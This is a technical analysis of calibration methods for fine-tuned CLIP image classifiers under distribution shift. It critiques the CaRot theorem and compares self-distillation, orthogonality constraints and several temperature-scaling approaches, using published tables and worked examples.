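| Distillation strength | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Accuracy on shifts | ECE on shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.25% | 0.0470 | 61.86% | 0.1356 |
| 0.4 | 83.26% | 0.0394 | 63.48% | 0.0933 |
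| 1.0 | 82.70% | 0.0465 | 64.10% | 0.0722 |
| 1.5 | 82.27% | 0.0511 | 64.12% | 0.0680 |
| 5.0 | 81.08% | 0.0631 | 63.60% | 0.0670 |

At a strength of 1.5, TRACER is better calibrated under shift than zero-shot CLIP and 5.7 points more accurate. But a developer without shifted images would have trouble finding this setting, because ImageNet ECE is lowest at 0.4, where ECE under shift is 37% higher than at 1.5.

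Updating TRACER's teacher less often has a similar effect to stronger distillation. When the interval grows from one step to 2,500, ECE under shift improves from 0.0732 to 0.0677, while ImageNet ECE worsens from 0.0446 to 0.0614 and ImageNet accuracy falls by 1.4 points. Accuracy under shift barely changes, staying between 63.98% and 64.22% at every interval tested.

The weights given to different training steps in the average also matter. Equal weights give 63.22% accuracy under shift, compared with 64.07% for TRACER's U-shaped weights. A steeper U gives 64.22% but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 0.85 points. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that giving more weight to the beginning and end of training also improves OOD calibration.

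Of the four distillation terms, contrastive relational distillation gives the best OOD accuracy on its own, and feature distillation gives the best calibration. CaRot uses only the relational term. Adding feature distillation to CaRot while keeping its EMA teacher unchanged would help show whether TRACER's small calibration gain comes from TRACER's teacher or its loss.

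## Do experiments support the bound?

CaRot improves OOD calibration, but that alone doesn't confirm the theorem behind it, because a method can work for reasons its designers didn't have in mind. Oh and colleagues also tested the theorem on synthetic data and concluded that it "empirically holds". This could mean any of three things:

- OOD error never exceeds the right side of the inequality.
- Models with lower ID calibration error and a larger smallest singular value tend to have lower OOD error.
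- Training that improves either of these ID quantities lowers OOD error as a result.

Experiments are not needed to confirm the inequality, because its right side is always far above the largest possible error. In the synthetic data, the ID quantities and OOD error are correlated. On CLIP, however, ID calibration error only weakly predicts OOD calibration error, and attempts to raise the smallest singular value have had no clear effect on OOD calibration.

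### A test on 111 small networks

Each synthetic example has 1,000 Gaussian features and a label of 0 or 1. In the ID data, two groups of 400 features are correlated with the label and the other 200 are noise. Oh and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random. To create the OOD test set, they shifted the means of the first group, which removed its correlation with the label, and halved the values of the second. A network that relied on the first group would do badly on this set.

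The experiment used three-layer networks trained without regularisation, with an orthogonality constraint on the last weight matrix, with self-distillation, or with both. The self-distillation teacher was a previously trained network of the same design, whereas CaRot uses a moving average. Varying the regularisation strength gave 111 networks.

For each of 111 networks, they measured the smallest singular value and ECE on ID data, and the mean squared error and ECE on OOD data. They took the reciprocal of the singular value so that lower is better for both ID measures, then rescaled each measure to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the networks and averaged the two into one score. They report strong correlations between this score and both OOD errors. They also give results for the best networks of each type, averaged over three runs.

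| Training | Smallest singular value | ID ECE | OOD squared error | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.09 | 0.1666 | 0.2581 | 0.2477 |
| Constraint | 4.96 | 0.1528 | 0.1932 | 0.1781 |
| Self-distillation | 3.14 | 0.1308 | 0.2170 | 0.1720 |
| Both | 6.60 | 0.1391 | 0.1877 | 0.1596 |

The singular value ranks the four rows correctly by OOD squared error. Neither ID measure alone ranks them correctly by OOD ECE, but the average of the two does, after each is standardised over the four rows. This is the best published evidence that the two ID terms jointly predict OOD calibration, although four rows are very few. The comparison also somewhat favours regularisation, because the baseline had no regularisation strength to tune.

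### What the synthetic test can show

The correlation can't test the inequality. Standardised scores average zero, so some are negative, and an OOD error can't be below a negative number. Oh and colleagues generated the data, so they could have calculated the true probability of each label and tested the inequality directly.

Standardising also gives the two ID terms equal weight, unlike the theorem. With CLIP's 512 features, lowering the smallest singular value from 1 to 0.99 raises the theorem's sum by about 5, while going from the best to the worst possible ID calibration raises it by at most 1. So the theorem, taken literally, ranks models almost entirely by their singular values.

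An average of two measures can also correlate with OOD error when only one of them does. If one measure had a correlation of 0.9 with OOD error, and the other was uncorrelated with both OOD error and the first measure, their average would still have a correlation of 0.64 with OOD error. Separate correlations for the two measures would show whether both are related to OOD error.

The data don't meet the theorem's assumptions either. The theorem requires each feature to have the same distribution in both domains, but the shift changes 800 of the 1,000 inputs. Applying the theorem to the network's internal features usually wouldn't solve this, because changing the inputs tends to change those features too. The shift probably also changes how likely a label is for a given input, because values in the first group that used to indicate label 1 no longer do.

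The singular values in the table are on the wrong scale for the theorem. The smallest singular value of a standardised covariance matrix can't exceed 1, but these range from 2.09 to 6.60. The researchers may not have divided by the number of examples, a step that their formula for the CLIP measurements also omits. That omission wouldn't change the correlations if every network used the same number of examples. But if the researchers didn't standardise the features, networks with larger feature values would get larger singular values, and the correlations could change.

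Overconfidence may explain much of the association. Because 15% of the labels are random flips, no network can be expected to exceed 85% accuracy on ID data, so a network that is nearly certain of every answer would have an ECE of at least about 0.15. The baseline's ECE is 0.1666. On OOD data, the squared error and ECE of such a network both equal its error rate, and the baseline's squared error (0.2581) is close to its ECE (0.2477). Its squared error is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning a probability of 50% every time.

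The baseline therefore looks like a network that has memorised noisy labels. Anything that lowers its confidence should reduce both ID and OOD error, whether or not the singular value matters. The constraint may lower confidence directly, because it limits the size of the last layer's weights and so makes large logits harder to produce. It can't work this way in CLIP, which rescales image vectors to length one after the projection. This could explain why the constraint lowers OOD ECE by 28% in the synthetic test but by only 2% when added to FLYP.

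### Raising the smallest singular value on CLIP

Oh and colleagues compared the 20 smallest singular values of CLIP's image features after contrastive fine-tuning with and without the constraint. The constraint raised these values, as intended, but OOD ECE barely changed.

They also varied the strength of the constraint in the full method, with the distillation coefficient fixed at 1.5.

| Constraint coefficient | ID ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE |
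|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0523 | 62.28% | 0.0772 |
| 0.1 | 0.0511 | 62.42% | 0.0779 |
| 0.2 (CaRot) | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |
| 0.5 | 0.0478 | 62.44% | 0.0798 |
| 1.0 | 0.0499 | 62.49% | 0.0781 |

OOD ECE is lowest without the constraint, but it varies by only 0.0026 across settings. ECE varies more on individual datasets. At a coefficient of 0.2, the constraint raises ECE on ObjectNet from 0.0910 to 0.1075 and slightly lowers it on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

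The direct penalty on the smallest singular value also made no real difference, with an OOD ECE of 0.0770, so the indirect constraint may not have failed simply because it was too weak. Oh and colleagues describe both kinds of regularisation as effective because they compare them with FLYP, which also lacks self-distillation.

These are single runs. Oh and colleagues give no error bars for ImageNet because of the compute required. Nam and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.004 in ECE between repeated runs on individual datasets, so the single runs here could miss a small effect in either direction, but not one comparable to self-distillation's, which lowers OOD ECE by 0.106.

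Results on other backbones are mixed. The earlier, unconstrained CaRot in *General Response* had a lower OOD ECE than the final version on ViT-L/14 but apparently a higher one on RN50. The final version had a slightly lower ID ECE on both backbones. These comparisons are only suggestive, since other training settings may have changed between versions.

The argument that perpendicular columns should raise the smallest singular value is also weak. Oh and colleagues argue that such columns give the features at least as high a rank, meaning at least as many linearly independent directions. But two columns with a cosine of 0.999 are already linearly independent, so the rank can be at its maximum while the smallest singular value is close to zero. The measurements on CLIP are therefore more convincing than the argument about rank.

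In fact, the smallest singular value can rise without any change in the model's predictions. Suppose two standardised features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, so the smallest singular value is 0.1, and a classifier computes the logit $2x_1 + x_2$. Now replace the features with their sum and their difference, each rescaled to variance 1. These are uncorrelated, so the smallest singular value is 1. The logit is still available, because

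$$2x_1 + x_2 = 1.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2).$$

A linear head with suitably adjusted weights gives every image the same logit as before, so its OOD error is unchanged, but the theorem's term $d/\sigma_{\min}$ has fallen from 20 to 2. The same construction works for any number of features if their covariance matrix is invertible. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the assumption about matching distributions may hold for the old features and fail for the new ones. For example, if the correlation differs on sketches, the variance of the sum differs too. The construction does show that a larger singular value can't reduce OOD error by itself, so a penalty can help only by changing what the encoder learns.

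### Does ID calibration predict OOD calibration?

Across training methods, ID calibration is somewhat informative about OOD calibration. Oh and colleagues report ID and OOD ECE for 18 ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned without weight averaging, including the variants in their ablations. The correlation between the two errors is 0.75. Excluding FT and FT with the orthogonality constraint, which have the highest ID and OOD errors, lowers it to 0.56. Several of the models are also near-copies of CaRot, so the 18 are not independent tests.

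The relationship breaks down when the strength of self-distillation changes and the constraint stays at 0.2.

| Distillation coefficient | ID ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0651 | 59.51% | 0.1803 |
| 0.5 | 0.0482 | 61.38% | 0.1377 |
| 1.0 | 0.0388 | 62.21% | 0.0997 |
| 1.5 (CaRot) | 0.0470 | 62.55% | 0.0791 |
| 2.0 | 0.0634 | 62.54% | 0.0781 |

Models trained with coefficients of 0 and 2.0 have almost the same ID ECE, but OOD ECE is more than twice as high at 0. Between 1.0 and 2.0, ID ECE rises by 63% while OOD ECE falls by 22%. A developer who chose the coefficient by ID ECE would pick 1.0, where OOD ECE is 26% higher than at 1.5.

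A general fall in confidence would explain this pattern. For example, a model might be overconfident by 4 points on photographs (ID) and by 12 points on sketches (OOD). If stronger distillation lowered its confidence by 8 points on both, it would be underconfident by 4 points on photographs and still overconfident by 4 points on sketches. Its OOD error would fall by two-thirds, but its measured ID error would not change, because neither ECE nor the theorem's squared error depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

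The results on individual datasets fit this account. When the coefficient rises from 1.0 to 2.0, ECE rises on ImageNet and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-R, where the model is 78% accurate, it rises from 0.0405 to 0.0785. ECE falls on the other four datasets, where the model is less accurate and starts out more overconfident. On ObjectNet, for instance, it falls from 0.1481 to 0.0829.

In the manuscript that reviewers saw in early 2024, Oh and colleagues tried a more extreme case, a teacher fixed at the zero-shot weights. Compared with FLYP, this almost doubled ID ECE, from 0.0643 to 0.1257, but roughly halved OOD ECE, from 0.1831 to 0.0936. They also averaged the weights of each of four fine-tuned models equally with those of zero-shot CLIP. ID ECE rose and OOD ECE fell for all four. FT's ID ECE more than doubled, from 0.0884 to 0.2129, while its OOD ECE fell from 0.2186 to 0.1764.

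Comparisons between methods can fail in the same way. Lipsum-FT is better calibrated than CaRot on ImageNet but worse under shift. In the early manuscript, label smoothing gave almost the same ID ECE with cross-entropy (0.0460) as with the contrastive loss (0.0459), but OOD ECE was lower with cross-entropy (0.1147) than with the contrastive loss (0.1295). The OOD result also counts against the idea in *General Response* that contrastive training has an inherent advantage because it keeps the small singular values relatively large.

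### Could the sum work even if its parts don't?

A defender of the theorem could reply that it concerns the sum of its terms, so a model with worse ID calibration could still have a lower sum if its smallest singular value were larger. Lipsum-FT could be worse than CaRot under shift because its features are less diverse, and strong distillation could help by making features more diverse. The explanation for distillation has some support, since self-distillation raised the smallest singular value by half in the synthetic test.

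There is also indirect evidence on CLIP. Oh and colleagues write that they chose a distillation coefficient of 1.5 using the smallest singular value. Choosing by ID ECE would have given 1.0, which had a worse OOD ECE. But this is one choice among five coefficients, two of which gave an OOD ECE below 0.08, so a random choice would have done as well 40% of the time.

Even if the singular value predicts OOD calibration well, it might not be a cause. Self-distillation could raise the singular value and improve OOD calibration through separate mechanisms. The direct penalty is the best available check, and it left OOD ECE unchanged. TRACER drops the orthogonality constraint, yet Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that its OOD calibration is slightly better than CaRot's on ViT-B/16.

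The early manuscript's version of the theorem used a measure of divergence between domains in place of the singular value. To support it, Oh and colleagues compared each model's output probabilities on ImageNet and on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, and found that CaRot's changed relatively little. But they set these distances beside calibration errors from the natural shifts, which are different OOD data. Similar outputs also don't guarantee good calibration. A model that gives the same probabilities for every image has a distance of zero, even if it is badly calibrated on both datasets.

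### What a decisive test would measure

To test whether the bound predicts OOD error, researchers would need dozens of CLIP models with the same backbone, fine-tuned with several methods, learning rates and training lengths. For each model, they would measure the smallest singular value and the calibration error on the same held-out ImageNet photographs, then the OOD error on each shifted dataset. They would need to fix the number of photographs, because small samples bias the smallest singular value downwards. For example, with 512 uncorrelated Gaussian features, 5,000 photographs give a value of about 0.46 instead of 1.

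The Brier score would be a better match for the theorem than ECE. Take $f_0$ in the theorem to be the true probability of the label. For a yes-or-no label, the expected Brier score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-f_0)^2] + \mathbb{E}[f_0(1-f_0)].$$

The first term on the right is the theorem's error $\varepsilon$, and the second is the same for every model on a given dataset. Researchers can't calculate $\varepsilon$ for one CLIP model without knowing the true probabilities, but the difference between two models' Brier scores on either ID or OOD data estimates the difference between their values of $\varepsilon$. For the same reason, the singular value's correct ranking of OOD squared error in the synthetic test is more relevant to the theorem than its ranking of ECE.

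The ID terms would then have to predict OOD error better than simpler measures, such as accuracy and average confidence on ImageNet. A strict test would be to fit the relationship on some methods, such as FT and FLYP, and use it to predict the OOD error of others, such as Lipsum-FT and CaRot. Without such a test, a strong correlation might mostly reflect the difference between standard fine-tuning and the other methods.

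Testing for causation would require repeated training runs with and without the direct singular-value penalty, both with and without self-distillation. If OOD ECE had a standard deviation of 0.002 across repeated runs, five runs with the penalty and five without would give a standard error of about 0.0013 for the difference, small enough to detect an effect of about 0.004. The comparison would also need to match the models' average confidence on ImageNet, in case the penalty helped only by lowering confidence.

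Oh and colleagues must already have some of the measurements, since they used the smallest singular value to choose CaRot's distillation coefficient. Publishing that singular value and the OOD error for each coefficient would be an easy first check.

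## Can temperature scaling on ImageNet do the same job?

CaRot improves OOD calibration whether or not its theorem explains why, but it requires a new training run with a second copy of the model. Temperature scaling works on an already trained model and needs only labelled validation images to choose one number. A reviewer quoted in *General Response* argued that, given CaRot's extra requirements, temperature scaling "still works as a more practical method". Another reviewer found CaRot's improvements very minor after temperature scaling.

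Oh and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each fine-tuned ViT-B/16 model, using ImageNet validation data.

| Method | ImageNet ECE before | ImageNet ECE after | ECE on shifts before | ECE on shifts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.0884 | 0.0463 | 0.2186 | 0.1259 |
| LP-FT | 0.0505 | 0.0382 | 0.1468 | 0.0979 |
| FLYP | 0.0635 | 0.0392 | 0.1836 | 0.1217 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.0384 | 0.0380 | 0.0914 | 0.0998 |
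| CaRot | 0.0470 | 0.0401 | 0.0791 | 0.0931 |

The reviewers have a point. Under shift, temperature scaling shrinks the gap between FT and CaRot by about three-quarters, from 0.1395 to 0.0328, and almost eliminates CaRot's lead over LP-FT.

But CaRot can be used without scaling, and its ECE on the shifts is then 0.0791. The ECE of scaled LP-FT is 24% higher, and that of scaled FT is 59% higher. However, a developer with only ImageNet data would probably scale CaRot, because scaling lowers its ECE on ImageNet from 0.0470 to 0.0401, but it also raises its ECE on the shifts by 18%.

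No fine-tuned model in the table has an ECE on the shifts as low as the zero-shot model's, which is 0.0736 before scaling and 0.0752 after. The scaled figure comes from *General Response*, not from the published table, whose zero-shot row is faulty.

The LP-FT row may also mix two training runs. Its scaled values equal those that *General Response* reports for the earlier run, which had an unscaled ECE of 0.1935 on the shifts. If the scaled values come from that run, scaling halved LP-FT's ECE on the shifts instead of cutting it by a third, and nobody has published scaled results for the final LP-FT model.

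### Why one temperature can help or harm

Suppose two hypothetical models each choose between two classes, and both are right on 82% of ImageNet photographs and 60% of sketches. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume each model's logit margin is constant across photographs and constant, but smaller, across sketches.

| Model | Images | Accuracy | Margin | Confidence before | Temperature | Confidence after |
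|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | ImageNet | 82% | 3 | 95% | 2 | 82% |
| Overconfident | Sketches | 60% | 2 | 88% | 2 | 73% |
| Cautious | ImageNet | 82% | 1 | 73% | 2/3 | 82% |
| Cautious | Sketches | 60% | 0.6 | 65% | 2/3 | 71% |

For the overconfident model, a temperature of 2 is right for ImageNet but too low for sketches, where it cuts calibration error from 28 points to 13. Removing the remaining error would take a temperature of about 4.9, which would lower confidence on ImageNet to 65%, 17 points below accuracy.

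The cautious model is underconfident on ImageNet, so fitting a temperature there raises its confidence on every dataset. On sketches, where it was already 5 points overconfident, the error grows to 11 points.

CaRot's results on individual datasets look like those of the cautious model. After scaling, its ECE falls from 0.0575 to 0.0437 on ImageNet-R but rises on the other four sets, including from 0.1075 to 0.1373 on ObjectNet. This suggests that CaRot's fitted temperature was below 1. Lipsum-FT has a similar but weaker pattern.

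FT resembles the overconfident model. After scaling, its ECE on ImageNet-R is 0.0484, almost the same as on ImageNet, even though ImageNet-R consists of renditions. Its ECE is still between 0.14 and 0.18 on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. FT classifies 70% of ImageNet-R correctly but only 44% to 53% of the other three sets, so how well a temperature transfers seems to depend more on how far accuracy falls than on how different the images look.

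The same pattern appears outside CLIP. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network in several ways and tested each version on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs. Temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.235 to 0.172 for ordinary cross-entropy, but raised it from 0.164 to 0.184 for label smoothing and from 0.148 to 0.178 for Mixup.

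The type of shift also mattered in their experiments. For cross-entropy models, scaling cut ECE from 0.419 to 0.057 on satellite images from new regions, but raised it from 0.258 to 0.362 on corrupted images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Scaling is therefore likely, but not certain, to help an overconfident model.

Zero-shot CLIP can need the opposite temperature correction from fine-tuned CLIP. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) found that zero-shot CLIP's ECE on the original CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images improved at a temperature of about 0.5 and worsened rapidly at higher temperatures.

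### Unbalanced data and Mixup

In reply to the reviewers, Oh and colleagues pointed out that a user can combine CaRot with temperature scaling, and that scaling can't improve accuracy. They also argued that scaling becomes less reliable when the validation images differ greatly from the test images. To show this, they used the small, unbalanced version of ImageNet described earlier, with the same imbalance in the validation set but not in the test sets.

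| Method, trained on unbalanced data | ECE on shifts before | ECE on shifts after |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.2266 | 0.1214 |
| LP-FT | 0.1787 | 0.1131 |
| FLYP | 0.0929 | 0.1044 |
| Early CaRot | 0.0877 | 0.0982 |

The results support only part of the argument. Scaling worsens the calibration of FLYP and CaRot, and both are better calibrated without it than any of the four models are with it. But the imbalance doesn't clearly make scaling less effective. Compared with training on the full dataset, ECE after scaling is lower for FT and FLYP and higher for LP-FT and CaRot. FLYP probably stops benefiting from scaling because it is much less overconfident beforehand, which is consistent with the example of the cautious model.

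Oh and colleagues also tested Mixup as an alternative to CaRot. Mixup lowered FT's unscaled ECE on the shifts from 0.2186 to 0.1806. After scaling, however, FT had an ECE of 0.1452 with Mixup and 0.1259 without it. Scaled LP-FT was also worse with Mixup, at 0.1221 compared with 0.0979. Mixup and temperature scaling both correct overconfidence, so their benefits aren't additive.

A variant called Mixup Inference in Training had almost the opposite effect. It barely changed FT's unscaled ECE on the shifts (0.2130), but after scaling, ECE was 0.1084, better than for ordinary FT. But accuracy on the shifts fell from 57.5% to 52.4%, a large loss for an ECE improvement of less than 0.02.

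### Fitting the temperature to damaged images

A developer who expects a shift can choose a higher temperature. In 2021, Tomani and colleagues proposed doing this by randomly altering the validation images and fitting the temperature to the altered copies. The model makes more mistakes on these copies, so an overconfident model needs a higher temperature for its confidence to match its accuracy. The method requires no images from the new setting.

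*General Response* compares temperatures fitted to ordinary and altered images.

| Method | ImageNet ECE: ordinary | ImageNet ECE: altered | ECE on shifts: ordinary | ECE on shifts: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0561 | 0.1873 | 0.0752 | 0.1444 |
| FT | 0.0463 | 0.0965 | 0.1259 | 0.0822 |
| LP-FT | 0.0382 | 0.1434 | 0.0979 | 0.1060 |
| FLYP | 0.0392 | 0.0539 | 0.1217 | 0.0866 |
| Early CaRot | 0.0397 | 0.0521 | 0.0941 | 0.0763 |

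These results support the reviewers' case more than those from ordinary temperature scaling. With a temperature fitted to altered images, FT's ECE on the shifts is 0.0822, which is 0.003 above that of the unscaled final version of CaRot. Standard fine-tuning with a single well-chosen temperature can therefore nearly match CaRot's OOD calibration.

This makes FT worse calibrated on ImageNet, where its ECE is twice as high as with an ordinary temperature and slightly higher than with no scaling. But FLYP improves on both the shifts and ImageNet. Its ECE on the shifts is 0.0866, less than half its unscaled value, and its ImageNet ECE is 0.0539, compared with 0.0635 unscaled.

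The method fails on two of the five models. It nearly doubles zero-shot CLIP's calibration error on the shifts, and it leaves LP-FT slightly worse calibrated than an ordinary temperature does. ImageNet ECE also rises the most for these two models, by 0.131 and 0.105, compared with 0.050 or less for the others. A developer might therefore treat a very large increase as a sign that the temperature is too high, although five models are too few to set a threshold.

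Accuracy is the remaining argument for CaRot. With or without temperature scaling, FT correctly classifies 57.5% of the shifted images, five points less than CaRot. Averaging FT's weights with the zero-shot model's closes that gap, raising accuracy to 62.4% with an ECE of 0.1209. A developer could then fit a temperature to the averaged model using altered images. Oh and colleagues tested averaging and scaling separately but not together, and the combination may be CaRot's strongest low-compute competitor.

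### Adding unrelated images

Altered photographs help only if the alterations resemble the shifts that the model later meets. Roschewitz and colleagues tested an even simpler way to raise the temperature:

1. Take the labelled validation set for the task.
2. Add about 10% as many photographs of textures, which have nothing to do with the task.
3. Give each texture photograph a target that divides the probability equally among all the classes.
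4. Choose the temperature that minimises cross-entropy on the combined set.

A confident prediction on a texture photograph gives most classes almost no probability, which makes the loss high. A higher temperature reduces that loss. The labelled images limit how high the temperature goes, because underconfident predictions on them also raise the loss.

Across eight classification tasks, ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images calibrated models under shift at least as well as a more complicated method designed for the purpose. It worked even on mammograms and tissue samples, which look nothing like photographs of textures. But it often made ID calibration worse, as altered images did for CLIP.

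The result also held for fine-tuned versions of large pre-trained models. Temperature scaling with texture images gave the best average of in-distribution and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks. These results are averaged over four or five pre-trained models, including CLIP, but the tests did not include the ImageNet shifts. The closest comparison is DomainNet with photographs as the training data.

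Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that training methods for calibration are unnecessary if the developer corrects confidence afterwards. They tested label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies confidently. After correction, none of these consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. This supports CaRot's reviewers, but the comparison left out self-distillation from a moving teacher, which also improves CLIP's accuracy under shift.

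Their evidence doesn't all favour correction after training. When models were trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, their calibration under distribution shift did not differ significantly from that of any method using texture images. A developer who controls training can therefore use either approach.

Ensembles need a different procedure. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models, texture images often worsened calibration under shift. Fitting an ordinary temperature to each model before averaging worked better.

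### Using images from the new setting

Fitting a temperature to labelled sketches would solve the problem for sketches, but labels are expensive. Unlabelled sketches are easier to collect, and several recent methods use them.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) adds a training loss that compares labelled photographs with unlabelled images from the new setting. The loss groups both sets by the model's confidence and pushes them towards the same estimated chance of a correct answer at each confidence level. An extra output layer, trained on the labelled photographs, estimates that chance for the unlabelled images.

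They tested the method on the shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-Sketch. For a large vision transformer, ECE was 0.558 without calibration and 0.537 with temperature scaling, so a temperature fitted to photographs barely helped. Their loss reduced it to 0.129. PseudoCal, an earlier method that blends unlabelled images to make artificial calibration data, reduced it to 0.157.

Dong and colleagues did not test CLIP, whose fine-tuned versions are much better calibrated before scaling. On the same sketches, FT has an ECE of 0.254 before scaling and 0.141 after it, while CaRot has an ECE of 0.070 without scaling or using any sketches before testing. The vision transformer was trained for 100 epochs and CLIP for ten, so these numbers can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that the failure of temperature scaling on one vision transformer doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuned CLIP.

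Two other methods adjust the temperature after seeing the test images, and both used CLIP:

- *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) fits CLIP's temperature so that its predictions on unlabelled test images match those of a second model trained on the task. This corrects the nearly uniform probabilities that CLIP's raw similarities produce. It is less suitable for fully fine-tuned CLIP, which has the opposite problem, and the second model is usually somewhat overconfident under shift itself.
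- *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) learns a temperature from altered copies of the test images, using the 10% with the most confident predictions and 50 training steps. Its tests include ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch, but the method is for CLIP models that adapt their text prompts at test time, not for fully fine-tuned ones.

### What each option needs

| Option | Extra training | Extra data | Tested on fully fine-tuned CLIP under the ImageNet shifts? |
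|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature scaling | None | Labelled ImageNet validation images | Yes |
| Scaling on altered images | None | Altered copies of the same images | Yes |
| Scaling with texture images | None | The same validation images and about 10% as many texture photographs | No, but tested on fine-tuned CLIP with other datasets |
| CaRot | A new run, with about 1.8 times FT's time per epoch | Validation images to choose its settings | Yes |
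| Frequency-aware gradient rectification | A new run, about 18% longer than usual | None from the new setting | No |
| Expectation consistency loss | A new run with an extra output layer | Unlabelled images from the new setting | No |

Zhang and colleagues propose frequency-aware gradient rectification, a training method that blurs fine detail in some training images and removes the part of any update that would worsen in-distribution calibration. They tested it on vision transformers and convolutional networks, but it is unknown whether the method would preserve CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions.

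For a model already trained with FT or FLYP, the best-supported choice is a temperature fitted to altered images, if some loss of calibration on ordinary photographs is acceptable. If most images will resemble ImageNet, a temperature fitted to unaltered images is safer. A developer about to start fine-tuning has more reason to choose CaRot, because it also improves accuracy under shift, but should then be wary of scaling it on ImageNet. Unlabelled images from the new setting are most useful when the developer knows what that setting will be, because a method fitted to sketches may not work on oddly framed photographs.
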